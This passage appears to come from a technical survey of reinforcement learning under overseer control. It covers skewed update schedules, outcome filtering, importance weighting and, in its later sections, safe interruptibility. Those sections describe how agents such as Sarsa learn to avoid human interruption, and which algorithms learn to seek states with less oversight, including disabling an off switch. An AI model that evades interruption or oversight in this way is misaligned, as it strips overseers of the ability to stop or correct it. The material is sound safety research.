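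If the estimates were all updated equally often, they would move in a straight line towards the values of the current policy. Here the path bends because the third estimate moves 40 times as fast as the first. By the time the first has closed 2% of its gap, the second has closed 17% and the third 55%. The bent path leads into a region where another policy looks best, and the targets jump to that policy's values. The agent passes through six policies in this way and returns to the first. One of the six is optimal, but the agent abandons it each time. In terms of reward, the optimal values lie between 86 and 94, while at one point on the cycle the estimates are about 8.6, 0 and −0.5.

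Chen's proof that the cycle lasts uses computer arithmetic with guaranteed bounds on rounding errors to show that small deviations from the cycle shrink to at most 63% of their size on each circuit. A separate argument shows that the noise in the returns may never be large enough to push the estimates off the cycle.

With steps that shrink like $1/n$, an observer might think the agent had settled on one policy, because each circuit of the cycle multiplies the total number of updates by about 260 trillion. With a constant step size of 0.001, the average path would complete a circuit in about 33,000 updates.

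Chen also sketches a proof that skew is harmless when the ratio of the largest to the smallest frequency is below $1/\gamma$. At a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is about 1.05, which allows a 51/49 split between two states but not 52/48. Chen's example has a ratio of 40. The true boundary between harmless and harmful skew is unknown.

In *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, from the same month as Chen's result, Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) prove that an agent with shared steps converges to the optimum even if the overseer chooses states at very unequal frequencies. They require that each episode's first action be chosen uniformly from those available in its state. The two results are consistent because the agents store different values. Chen's agent keeps one value per state, so it ranks two actions by comparing estimates of different next states, which move at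 different speeds. Oliviers and Vinnicombe's agent keeps one value per state-action pair, so it ranks actions by comparing estimates within a single state, and the uniform choice makes those estimates move at the same speed.

### How own-count steps cause harm

Oliviers and Vinnicombe show that an overseer can trap an agent that stores one value per state-action pair without neglecting the preferred action. Their example has three states in a ring and a discount factor of 0.9. In each state, "move" gives a reward of 1 and leads to the next state, while "stay" gives no reward. The best policy is to move in every state. The overseer chooses the first pair of each episode based on the agent's current policy, and the agent updates only that pair, using a step size of $1/k$ for the pair's $k$th update.

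Suppose the agent stays in state 1 and moves in states 2 and 3, with all estimates near 1.6. The intended cycle then runs as follows.

1. The overseer starts 40% of episodes with moving in state 2, 40% with moving in state 3 and 20% with staying in state 2. Moving in state 3 pays 1 and takes the agent to state 1, where it stays and earns nothing more. This return is below the estimate, so the estimate falls until the agent prefers to stay in state 3 as well.
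2. The overseer now starts every episode with staying in state 1. The return is 0, so the estimate for staying there falls until the agent prefers to move.
3. The agent now stays only in state 3. The overseer repeats the first two steps one state further back, and then does so once more. After six changes of policy the agent is back where it began.

In every state, the overseer gives the preferred action at least as many updates as the other one. The agent keeps lowering its estimate of a good action because it evaluates that action together with a bad one further along the ring.

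Exploration might break the cycle, so Oliviers and Vinnicombe have the overseer choose the first pair completely at random in 10% of episodes, and end each episode with probability 0.1 after every action. The agent now sometimes finds the optimal policy by chance. When it does, the overseer gives all pairs equally many updates, and the average targets jump to about 5.3 for moving and 4.3 for staying. With equal steps, the estimates for moving would rise faster and the agent would tend to keep the optimal policy.

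But moving has received more updates than staying during the cycle, so its own-count steps are smaller. If it has received twice as many, the step sizes might be 0.001 for moving and 0.002 for staying. If both estimates start at 1.6, an average update then raises the estimate for moving by about 0.0037 and the estimate for staying by about 0.0053. The estimate for staying soon overtakes the estimate for moving in some state, and the agent leaves the optimal policy.

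Oliviers and Vinnicombe started their runs with estimates of 2 for moving in states 1 and 2 and for staying in state 3, and 1 for the other three state-action pairs. In 99.6% of runs, all six estimates settled near 1.615, with both actions tied in every state. The other 0.4% reached the optimum. At the tie, small fluctuations keep changing which action has the higher estimate, so the policy never settles.

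Step sizes based on each pair's own update count work for a fixed skew because the pair's past share of updates matches its present share. Here the two shares may not match, because the past share comes from one set of policies and the agent applies the correction under another.

### Learning from every pair in the episode

The examples so far update only the first pair of each episode. The more common first-visit version updates every pair in the episode, using the return from that pair's first appearance onwards. This makes better use of the data, but the overseer no longer fully controls the update frequencies, because the agent's policy determines which pairs appear.

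Oliviers and Vinnicombe extend their ring to 13 states for this case. Moving gives a reward of 1 and reaches the next state with a probability of about 0.512; otherwise the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9999, and one episode in 10,000 starts with a random pair. The overseer again chooses the other starts according to the current policy, and the agent uses own-count steps. At every point in the intended cycle, the agent's policy is to stay in either one state or two neighbouring states, and this block of states moves backwards around the ring.

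Without noise, the estimates for both actions approach about 1.971 in every state, whereas moving is worth about 2.050 under the optimal policy. Although this difference is small, an agent that stays in one of the 13 states earns nothing when it starts there and, averaged over all starting states, about 16% less than the optimum.

For the noisy version the evidence comes from simulation. Oliviers and Vinnicombe ran 40,000 simulations of a billion episodes each. To imitate an agent late in its training, they began with $M$ earlier updates for each "stay" action and about twice as many for each "move" action. For $M$ between 3,000 and 12,000, the fraction of runs that escaped was roughly

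$$\left(\frac{2200}{M}\right)^{5.4},$$

or about 19% at the lower end and 0.01% at the upper end. They continued a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion episodes, and none escaped. Eight further runs with $M = 100{,}000$ also remained trapped for a trillion episodes. The trapped agents were often close to success, since they held the optimal policy in about 15% of episodes.

This is strong evidence that first-visit learning can fail forever, but not a proof. Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that the noise-free version has the inferior limit. A noisy agent could still escape eventually through a rare run of luck, and a proof of convergence would have to show that it always does.

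### Correcting for the current choice

For the version that updates only the first pair, Oliviers and Vinnicombe also give a repair. Let $f(s)$ be the current probability that an episode starts in state $s$, and let $g(a\mid s)$ be the current probability that it then begins with action $a$. The agent divides a shared step size $\alpha$ by the second probability:

$$\text{step} = \frac{\alpha}{g(a\mid s)}, \qquad \text{effective rate} = f(s)\,g(a\mid s)\,\frac{\alpha}{g(a\mid s)} = f(s)\,\alpha .$$

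All actions in a state now move at the same average rate. Different states may still move at different rates.

This is enough to make every change of policy an improvement, apart from noise. Suppose the agent prefers action $a$ in state $s$, and an average update closes a fraction $\beta$ of the gap for every action there. The lead of another action $b$ over $a$ becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,\bigl[Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)\bigr] + \beta\,\bigl[q_\pi(s,b)-q_\pi(s,a)\bigr].$$

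The first bracket is zero or negative, because $a$ was ahead. If $b$ takes the lead, the second bracket must be zero or positive, so $b$ is at least as good as $a$ under the current policy. By the policy improvement theorem, the new policy is then at least as good as the old one in every state. There are only finitely many policies, so the improvements end at an optimal one.

Noise can still cause a change for the worse, particularly just after a switch, when the two estimates are almost equal. Oliviers and Vinnicombe show that, with some fixed probability, a short run of favourable updates gives the current action a small lead over every worse one, the average movement then widens that lead, and later noise never erases it. Each new policy therefore has at least a fixed chance of being replaced only by a better one, or of lasting forever if it is already optimal. Because the agent has unlimited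 attempts, it eventually settles on an optimal policy with probability 1.

In the example with safe and risky actions, the repaired steps are nine times as large for the action with 10% of the updates as for the one with 90%. When the agent prefers the risky action, the risky action's lead now grows, because its gap to 10 is larger than the safe action's gap to 9.5. Own-count steps would not have removed the tie. The risky action receives about 89% of all updates there, so its count stays high even during the brief periods when its current share is 10%.

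The agent has to know $g(a\mid s)$ at each update, but not how often the overseer chooses each state. That helps in large problems, where there can be far more states than actions in each state. Oliviers and Vinnicombe give the example of chess, which has around $10^{45}$ positions but only tens of legal moves in each. The agent already knows the action probabilities if it picks its own first action, but must learn them from the overseer if the overseer picks that action.

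The theorem also requires every pair to have a fixed minimum chance of starting an episode, and a shared step size $\alpha$ that meets the Robbins-Monro conditions without shrinking too abruptly. An action with a 1% chance gets a step 100 times as large as the base step, which makes its estimate noisier. No comparable theorem yet covers the first-visit version.

### Overseers who react to the agent's policy

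Discounted Q-learning still works when the overseer reacts to the agent's policy. In Monte Carlo control, such an overseer can keep the agent at an inferior policy indefinitely without falsifying any returns or ruling out any state-action pair.

The overseer need not intend this. For example, a driving instructor might see that the learner prefers the main road, assign the back road for nine trips out of ten, and reverse the assignment when the preference changes. This is the pattern that trapped the agent with the safe and risky actions, though it seems a sensible way to balance the practice. Giving the preferred action more practice doesn't always fix the problem either. In Oliviers and Vinnicombe's ring of three states, the preferred action gets enough updates, but its smaller own-count steps can give it a lower effective rate than another action. They report that in initial experiments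 the agent reached the optimum when, in each state, the preferred action's effective rate was at least as high as any other's, but they haven't proved this.

An overseer who wants the agent to find the best policy can still send it to whichever state currently causes trouble, as long as the first action there is chosen uniformly at random and the agent uses shared steps. If the overseer chooses actions unevenly, the agent needs to know the probabilities. It cannot recover them from its overall counts, because these mix periods in which the overseer followed different rules. Separate counts for each policy would avoid the mixing, but ten states with two actions each already allow 1,024 policies.

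An overseer could try to use the trap deliberately to keep an agent away from a risky action. In the earlier example, this works if the agent starts with low estimates, but not if it already knows the risky action's value. Even when it works, the agent occasionally switches to the risky action, and the repaired step size would free it from the trap.

The environment also limits what such an overseer can do. Oliviers and Vinnicombe show that each state-action pair's estimate ends up between the pair's lowest and highest values under the policies that keep recurring. The cart's targets are at least 6 for delivering and at most 2 for returning, so it must eventually prefer delivering. From then on, driving is worth at least 3.5 and waiting at most 3. These ranges don't overlap, so no reactive schedule can keep the cart in the depot if every pair keeps receiving enough updates. The targets for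 the safe and risky actions do overlap, ranging from 5 to 9.5 and from 5.5 to 10, which gives the overseer room to keep the two estimates equal.

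## Selecting updates by outcome: the agent solves a different problem

An overseer who sees each outcome before deciding whether to accept the update can keep the delivery cart in the depot even if every pair continues to receive updates. The overseer only needs to discard the updates from a little over two thirds of the successful deliveries. The cart then learns that deliveries seldom succeed, and its limit policy is to wait.

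### The reweighted problem

An outcome $o$ is the reward and next state that follow an action. Let $p(o\mid s,a)$ be its probability and $T(o)$ the Q-learning target it produces. If the overseer keeps an update with probability $k(s,a,o)$, the average target among the kept updates is

$$\frac{\sum_o p(o\mid s,a)\,k(s,a,o)\,T(o)}{\sum_o p(o\mid s,a)\,k(s,a,o)} .$$

When $k$ depends only on the pair, it is the same in every term and cancels. The overseer then changes how often the pair receives updates, but not the values that discounted Q-learning reaches.

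When $k$ depends on the outcome, it doesn't cancel. The agent sees outcomes with the probabilities

$$\tilde p(o\mid s,a) = \frac{p(o\mid s,a)\,k(s,a,o)}{\sum_{x} p(x\mid s,a)\,k(s,a,x)} .$$

These add up to 1, so they define another Markov decision process with the same discount factor. Its Bellman map is also a contraction, and under the usual step-size conditions Q-learning converges to the optimal values of this new process rather than those of the original. Basing step sizes on the agent's own counts doesn't help, because the agent can count only the updates it receives.

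For the cart, suppose the overseer keeps every failed delivery and a fraction of the successful ones:

| Successful deliveries kept | Average delivery reward in the data | Value of waiting | Value of driving | Limit policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 3 | 4 | drive and deliver |
| 50% | 4 | 2.33 | 2.67 | drive and deliver |
| 25% | 2.4 | 2 | 1.7 | wait |
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | wait |

The policy changes when the overseer keeps only one in three successful deliveries, which lowers the average delivery reward to 3. If the overseer instead discarded two thirds of all deliveries regardless of outcome, the values would stay at 3 and 4.

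Selection can only reweight outcomes that occur. By choosing which updates to keep, the overseer can move the average delivery reward anywhere between 0 and 12. But waiting always gives a reward of 1 and leads to the depot, so filtering its outcomes can't make waiting look better or worse.

Statisticians make the same distinction when data are missing. Missing data are "ignorable" if the chance of losing an observation depends only on what came before it, and "nonignorable" if it depends on the lost observation itself. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual estimate of a policy's value remains consistent when missingness is ignorable but can be biased when it is nonignorable. In the paper's simulation, higher rewards made the rest of a trajectory more likely to be missing, and the estimates were about 0.6 too low. Confidence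 intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 90% of runs with 500 trajectories and 82% with 1,000, because more data narrowed them around the wrong value. Wang and colleagues also point out that the kind of missingness cannot be determined from the observed data alone, so an agent in the cart's position has no way to notice the filter.

### Deleting whole episodes

Overseers often discard an entire episode because of how it ended. This also affects the earlier steps, since a transition remains in the data only if the rest of its episode turned out acceptably. Let $h(s')$ be the probability that an episode which has reached state $s'$ survives. The surviving data then have transition probabilities

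$$\tilde p(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')}{\sum_x p(x\mid s,a)\,h(x)} .$$

This reweighting is called Doob's $h$-transform in probability theory. For processes without actions, *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021) gives the new transition probability as the old one multiplied by $h$ at the next state and divided by $h$ at the current state. According to *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025), the transformed process generates the same collection of trajectories as running the original process and keeping only those that meet the condition. The agent therefore learns about an environment whose random transitions favour survival at every step.

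The formula assumes that the chance of survival from $s'$ onwards doesn't depend on how the agent got there. If the overseer keeps episodes whose total reward exceeds a threshold, the state has to include the running total for this to hold.

This kind of deletion can defeat the overseer's purpose. Orseau and Armstrong warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce bias, and they refer to an example by Stuart Armstrong. In it, an agent starts by choosing $a$ or $b$. Action $b$ leads to a state worth 1/2. Action $a$ leads to a junction, from which the agent reaches a reward of either 2/3 or 0. We can assume these are equally likely, so the junction is worth 1/3. The true values at the start are therefore $\gamma/3$ for $a$ and $\gamma/2$ for $b$.

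Now suppose a human interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the state with no reward, and the overseer deletes those episodes so that the agent won't learn from the interruptions. In the remaining data, the junction always leads to the reward of 2/3, so action $a$ appears to be worth $2\gamma/3$ and the agent chooses it. The human then interrupts half of the agent's episodes, whereas choosing $b$ would have avoided interruptions entirely.

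Partial deletion can have the same effect. If the overseer deletes a fraction $d$ of the interrupted episodes, the good outcome makes up $1/(2-d)$ of what remains at the junction, and the agent prefers $a$ when

$$\gamma\,\frac{2/3}{2-d} > \frac{\gamma}{2}, \qquad\text{that is, when } d > \frac{2}{3}.$$

The agent still chooses correctly at a deletion rate of 60%, but not at 70%. Every pair receives infinitely many updates in both cases.

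The limit also depends on the policy that generates the data. Suppose the human interrupts exactly when the agent acts recklessly in the state with no reward, and the overseer deletes every interrupted episode. If the agent is reckless there 90% of the time while collecting data, $h$ is 0.1 in that state and the agent learns to prefer $a$. If it is reckless 10% of the time, $h$ is 0.9 and the agent learns to prefer $b$. The environment and the deletion rule are the same in both cases, and recklessness doesn't change the reward. If the agent's own changing policy generates the data, $h$ changes as the agent learns, and so does the problem it is solving.

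An overseer who removed only the reckless steps, and left the rest of each episode in place, would be selecting by pair. The agent would still see that the junction leads to the bad state half the time. As long as a few of the reckless steps remained, it would learn the true values. (Safe interruptibility, the property that Orseau and Armstrong want to guarantee, is the subject of the next section.)

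### Learning only from successes

Training on successes is probably the most common form of selection by outcome. Whether it favours lucky gambles depends on what the agent does with the successes and on how the overseer defines success.

*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) provides a good test problem. A safe action always gives a reward of 2. A risky action gives 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses each action half the time, so its average reward is 1.5. One agent estimates each action's average reward from the kept episodes and takes the action with the higher estimate. Another imitates the kept episodes, choosing each action as often as it appears in them.

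| Episodes kept | Value learner's choice | Imitator's share of risky actions | Imitator's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward of at least 2 | risky | 1% | 1.99 |
| reward above 2 | risky | 100% | 1 |
| each with probability reward/100 | risky | 33% | 1.67 |

The value learner chooses the risky action under all three rules because it never sees the failures, and the action yields 100 in every episode that remains. The imitator does better under the first and third rules because an action that often fails appears less often among the successes, so failures still make the imitator less likely to choose it.

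Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that this advantage of imitation is general. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that generated the data, $h(s,a)$ the chance of success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $h(s)$ the chance of success from $s$ overall, the imitator's policy is

$$\pi_+(a\mid s) = \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{h(s,a)}{h(s)} .$$

Actions with an above-average chance of success become more likely. Russo proves that one exact step of this kind never lowers the true success rate from any state, even in a random environment. But the improvement may be tiny. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent initially chooses them equally often, one step raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

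This guarantee concerns the success rate, which may not be what the designer cares about. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example in which one action always pays 1, another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and a third never pays exactly 1. The data contain all three equally often. An agent that imitates the episodes with a reward of 1 gets that reward 83% of the time, up from 50% in the data, but it takes the gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. More data from the same policy would not change this. Collecting fresh data with the new policy and repeating the step would halve the odds of the gamble each time, reducing its share to about 3% after five rounds in total.

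Repeating the process does not correct a bad definition of success. In the table above, a threshold just over 2 excludes the safe action. Russo gives a less extreme example with 100 actions. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5, with most rewards close to 0 or 1, and one reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. A moderately high threshold works better than keeping each episode with a probability equal to its reward, because the reliable action passes the threshold much more often than the others. If the threshold is too high, mainly the volatile actions pass, and the imitator does worse than the policy it started from.

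Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, consider methods that label each episode with the outcome it achieved and then imitate it as an example of how to achieve that outcome. They find that these methods don't necessarily improve the policy, though a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions. Russo's result, by contrast, applies to a single, fixed definition of success.

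Some selection rules favour risk even without a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) analyses a model that amounts to keeping each step with probability $e^{r}$, where the rewards $r$ are zero or negative. An action that always gives a reward of −1 is kept 37% of the time. One that gives 0 or −10 with equal probability is kept 50% of the time, although its average reward is −5. Levine explains that the resulting policy is chosen as if the agent had some control over the environment's randomness and could avoid the bad outcome. Holding the transition probabilities at their true values and optimising only the policy corrects this.

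A milder version appears in *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), where the agent learns from a stored return only if it exceeds the current estimate. If the cart estimated its average delivery reward only this way, the estimate would climb towards 12. The method also makes ordinary updates from all recent experience, which pull the estimate back down.

### When outcomes are deterministic

If each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, $\tilde p$ equals $p$ and selection by outcome reduces to selection by pair. Q-learning then finds the correct values from successful episodes alone, as long as every pair still appears in some of them. Text generation has deterministic transitions because each new word is added to the text so far. This matters for the filtering of language-model data discussed later.

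Russo explains that successful trajectories contain both good actions and good luck. An imitator can reproduce only the actions, so it may end up in states that the successful trajectories rarely visited. Without random transitions, it visits each state as often as those trajectories did. Paster and colleagues prove that an imitator can reliably achieve a chosen outcome if and only if selecting for that outcome leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Their method therefore groups episodes by features that luck doesn't affect and labels each group with its average return. On the gambling task, it earned the maximum of 1, while imitation based on each episode's own return earned −0.02 at best.

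Deleting unsuccessful episodes biases Monte Carlo learning even when outcomes aren't random, because it removes the agent's later mistakes from the returns. The average return of the remaining episodes therefore overestimates the value of the policy that generated them.

### Importance weights

An agent can undo the selection if it knows the probability $k$ with which the overseer kept each update. As when correcting for uneven update frequencies, it divides its step size by that probability:

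$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{\alpha}{k(s,a,o)}\,\bigl[T(o) - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

On average $k$ cancels, so the expected update is the same as with complete data. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, such weights reduce the bias from about −0.6 to between −0.02 and 0.02.

Weighting the updates makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the cart makes 10,000 deliveries and the overseer keeps every failure but only 1% of the successes. About 50 successes remain, each with a weight of 100. The weighted average is nearly correct in expectation, but its standard error is about 0.43, compared with 0.06 for the complete data. The base step size also has to stay below 0.01, or a single success would push the estimate past its target.

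The weights multiply over a whole episode. If the overseer keeps each step's outcome with probability 0.9, and an episode is kept only if all of its steps are, then a kept episode needs a weight of about 8 if it has 20 steps and about 38,000 if it has 100.

In *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, Armstrong shows that such weights can fail even when every possible episode occurs infinitely often. His weights correct for the choice of actions rather than for the filtering of outcomes, but the arithmetic is the same. The agent is evaluating a policy that chooses equally between rewards of −1 and −3, which has a value of −2. In episode $n$, the agent's actual behaviour produces the −1 with probability only $1/(2n\ln n)$. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the −1 keeps occurring, each time with a weight of $n\ln n$, while the weights of all the −3 episodes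 so far add up to only about $n/2$.

Each −1 therefore pulls the weighted average almost to −1, after which it drifts back towards −3 without ever settling at −2. An observer would be unlikely to notice, because the expected number of such episodes between the millionth and trillionth episodes is about 0.35. Armstrong also proves that the correction works if rare behaviour fades more slowly. For example, it works if the agent follows the policy under evaluation with an independent probability of $1/\ln n$ in each state of episode $n$, and this policy can reach every pair.

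### Separating the choice of pair from the choice of outcome

Prioritized replay, a widely used technique, combines both kinds of selection. The agent stores past transitions and more often replays those with the largest gaps between target and estimate. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) explains that this changes the solution the estimates converge to. To correct for this, the method uses importance weights raised to a power $\beta$, which gives no correction at 0 and a full correction at 1.

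Take the action that pays 100 one time in a hundred, and suppose the agent replays each transition with a probability proportional to its gap to the power 0.6. Without weights, the expected update is zero when

$$0.01\,(100-Q)^{1.6} = 0.99\,Q^{1.6},$$

which gives an estimate of about 5.4 for an action worth 1. The agent would choose it over the safe reward of 2. With $\beta = 0.4$ the estimate is about 3.3, still too high, and it falls below 2 only when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.7.

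Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof raised $\beta$ from 0.4 towards 1 during training. All their agents eventually learned to take the safe action, but those with prioritized replay averaged 1.59 over training, compared with 1.97 for those with uniform replay. To fix this, the researchers used priorities to select a pair and then replayed one of its stored outcomes at random. The agent can still concentrate on the pairs with the largest gaps, but it sees each pair's outcomes in the proportions stored in its memory. On a slippery grid with a large penalty for falling into holes, this raised the success rate late in training from 62% to 87%.

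An overseer can follow the same principle by choosing which pair to show the agent, then drawing one of that pair's recorded outcomes at random. This requires no weights and no knowledge of how likely the outcomes are.

### Outcomes that are never kept

Reweighting can't correct for an outcome the overseer never keeps, because its weight would be $1/0$ and the kept data contain no examples of it to weight. If every failed delivery is missing from the log, a cart that fails 1% of its deliveries and one that fails 99% have identical delivery records, all with a reward of 12, so no method can tell them apart from those records. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that every outcome has at least some fixed positive chance of remaining in the data.

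Even when every outcome sometimes survives, the agent has to know how likely each one is to survive. In general, it can't estimate these probabilities from the incomplete data alone. Wang and colleagues use a "shadow variable", which helps to predict the missing outcome but has no separate effect on whether it goes missing. In hospital records of patients with sepsis, they used an earlier measurement of consciousness to correct for early discharge.

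An overseer who designs the filter can avoid this problem by recording the probability of keeping each episode and weighting the kept episodes by the inverse of that probability. In Armstrong's deletion example, if the overseer kept a random 5% of the interrupted episodes and gave each a weight of 20, the agent would correctly choose $b$, but without the weights it would still choose $a$.

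## Interruptions: when the overseer overrides the agent's actions

An overseer can also take control while the agent is acting. If the agent learns that interruptions cost it reward, it may avoid situations in which a human can stop it. Deleting the interrupted episodes can instead lead the agent into interruptions, as in Armstrong's example. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning rules that avoid both problems, and they call an agent with such a rule safely interruptible. For tabular agents, safe interruptibility depends mainly on one term in the update, but the proof also requires data about the actions the overseer wants to prevent.

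### A robot that learns to stay indoors

In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which the designers consider more important. However, it rains half the time, and then a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

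The robot learns this because its data record the shutdown as a possible outcome of going to fetch a box. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. During the interruption, the robot follows an interruption policy the designers chose, and it updates the values of the actions it actually carries out. Shutting down in the rain then has its own value, and every update for carrying a box still has a reward of 1. The human affects how often each pair receives updates but not what those updates contain, so the interruption is a form of selection by pair.

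If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the interruption policy, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\dot\pi(a\mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the human presses the stop button in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys. Orseau and Armstrong allow $\theta_t$ to be below 1 because an agent that always obeyed might never try some actions, but they require it to rise to 1.

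A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. More precisely, given the agent's history up to time $t$, including past interruptions, and assuming no more follow, the value of its policy from then on must approach the value of an optimal policy as $t$ grows. This must hold for every rule for pressing the button and every interruption policy, with some schedule $\theta_t$ that rises to 1.

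### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Orseau and Armstrong compare learning rules on a problem with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ gives 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, $a$ gives 1 and leads back to the first, but the human may force the agent to take $b$, which gives 0.

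Without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$, and staying in the first state is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. If the human's override succeeds at least half the time, always taking $a$ is worth at most

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5} = 1.75,$$

even if no further interruptions follow the first possible one. An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives therefore stays in the first state, where the human never interrupts it.

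Q-learning doesn't learn this. Its target for $a$ in the first state uses the value of the best action in the second state, whichever action the human forces there. The estimates approach 2 for $a$ and $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$ for $b$, so the agent prefers $a$. As before, selection by pair doesn't change the limit of discounted Q-learning.

Sarsa is a closely related on-policy method, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action that each update uses. Its target contains the value of the action $A'$ that the agent actually takes next:

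$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[R + \gamma\,Q(s',A') - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

If the human forces $b$ in the second state, Sarsa's target for going there includes the low value of $b$. Suppose that $b$ also leads back to the first state and that exploration has faded. Always taking $a$ is then worth $2 - 2\theta/3$, so Sarsa prefers the first state once $\theta$ exceeds 0.3. Since $\theta$ must rise to 1, Sarsa is not safely interruptible.

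The repair, which Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, changes only the next action in the target. It draws $A'$ from the agent's own policy $\pi$, even if the human makes the agent do something else. If the human forces $b$ in the second state, the target still usually contains the value of $a$. The expected updates then match those of Sarsa without interruptions, and the estimates converge to the optimal values if exploration fades but never stops.

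Safe interruptibility can reduce the reward an agent earns. If the human always forces $b$ in the second state, the Q-learning agent keeps going there and earns a discounted return of about 1.33, when it could have earned 1.8. Sarsa correctly estimates the reward it will receive if the interruptions continue. The designers still want the agent to ignore the interruptions when learning, because otherwise it has a reason to avoid human control.

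### Obeying more often while still trying everything

The hardest case for learning is a state in which the human always presses the button. If the agent always obeyed there, it would never update any action outside the interruption policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent's random exploration and its disobedience fade together. At the $n$th visit to a state, the agent explores with probability $\varepsilon_n$ and obeys with probability $\theta_n$, where

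$$\varepsilon_n = \frac{c}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \theta_n = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt n},$$

and the constants $c$ and $c'$ lie between 0 and 1. With $m$ actions, each action then has a probability of at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon_n\,(1-\theta_n)}{m} = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}.$$

These probabilities sum to infinity, so the extended Borel-Cantelli lemma guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often.

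But "infinitely often" can be extremely rare. Take two actions and constants of 1, and consider an action that the interruption policy never takes and that the agent doesn't currently prefer. Its expected number of updates in the first million visits is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{1{,}000{,}000}\frac{1}{2n} \approx 7.2 .$$

Without interruptions, the same exploration would give it about 1,000 updates. With interruptions, each further update takes about 7.4 times as many visits as the last, so 20 updates would take more than $10^{17}$ visits.

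By the freezing criterion for discounted Q-learning, a shared step size of $1/n$ would freeze this action's value. Even if every update took place in this one state, the expected steps after the first 100 visits would add up to only

$$\sum_{n>100}\frac{1}{2n}\times\frac{1}{n} \approx 0.005 .$$

The agent would close about half a percent of the remaining gap, however long it went on learning.

Larger shared steps don't help. The action that the human forces receives almost every update, so the squares of the shared steps $\alpha_n$ must have a finite sum for its noise to die out. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

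$$\Bigl(\sum_n \frac{\alpha_n}{n}\Bigr)^2 \le \sum_n \alpha_n^2 \,\sum_n \frac{1}{n^2},$$

so the steps that go to the rare action have a finite sum as well. With this schedule, Q-learning therefore in effect needs own-count steps, and even then the estimate rests on only about seven observations after a million visits.

Orseau and Armstrong also offer a slower schedule, $\varepsilon_t = c/\ln t$ and $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\ln t$, where $t$ is the total time. The table compares the two schedules for an agent that spends every step in this state, with the constants set to 1.

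| | Square-root schedule | Logarithmic schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ignoring the button after a million steps | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| Updates to the rare action by then | 7 | about 3,100 |
| Its value with a shared step of $1/n$ | freezes | freezes |
| Its value with a shared step of $n^{-0.6}$ | freezes | converges |
| Its value with an own-count step of $1/k$ | converges | converges |

The logarithmic schedule supplies far more data, but only because the agent still ignores one press in fourteen.

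Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta$ could rise faster. Its speed is limited because the agent can take an action outside the interruption policy only when it ignores the button. The probabilities of ignoring it must therefore have an infinite sum. They could fall like $1/n$, for example, but then exploration would have to fade very slowly, perhaps like $1/\ln n$.

### When the overseer inspects the whole policy

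Some overseers consider more than the current state when deciding whether to override an agent. For example, a supervisor might test an agent in a simulator and override it in reality if it misbehaves in the test. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes such cases with a modified-action Markov decision process. This adds a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ to the usual model, which gives the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its whole policy is $\pi$. The same model can describe a damaged motor or anything else that makes actions differ from the agent's choices.

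They distinguish two ways in which an agent might evade such modifications. It can steer towards states with less oversight, perhaps by disabling an off switch, or it can change its policy so that the overseer doesn't intervene. Which of these it learns depends on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | What it uses to judge the future | Limit | Seeks states with less oversight | Adapts its policy to the overseer |
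|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best estimate in the next state | optimal values without modifications | no | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | next action drawn from its own policy | optimal values without modifications | no | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | next action actually carried out | values under the modifications, if a consistent solution exists | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | total reward of whole policies | highest actual reward, if the search succeeds | yes | yes |

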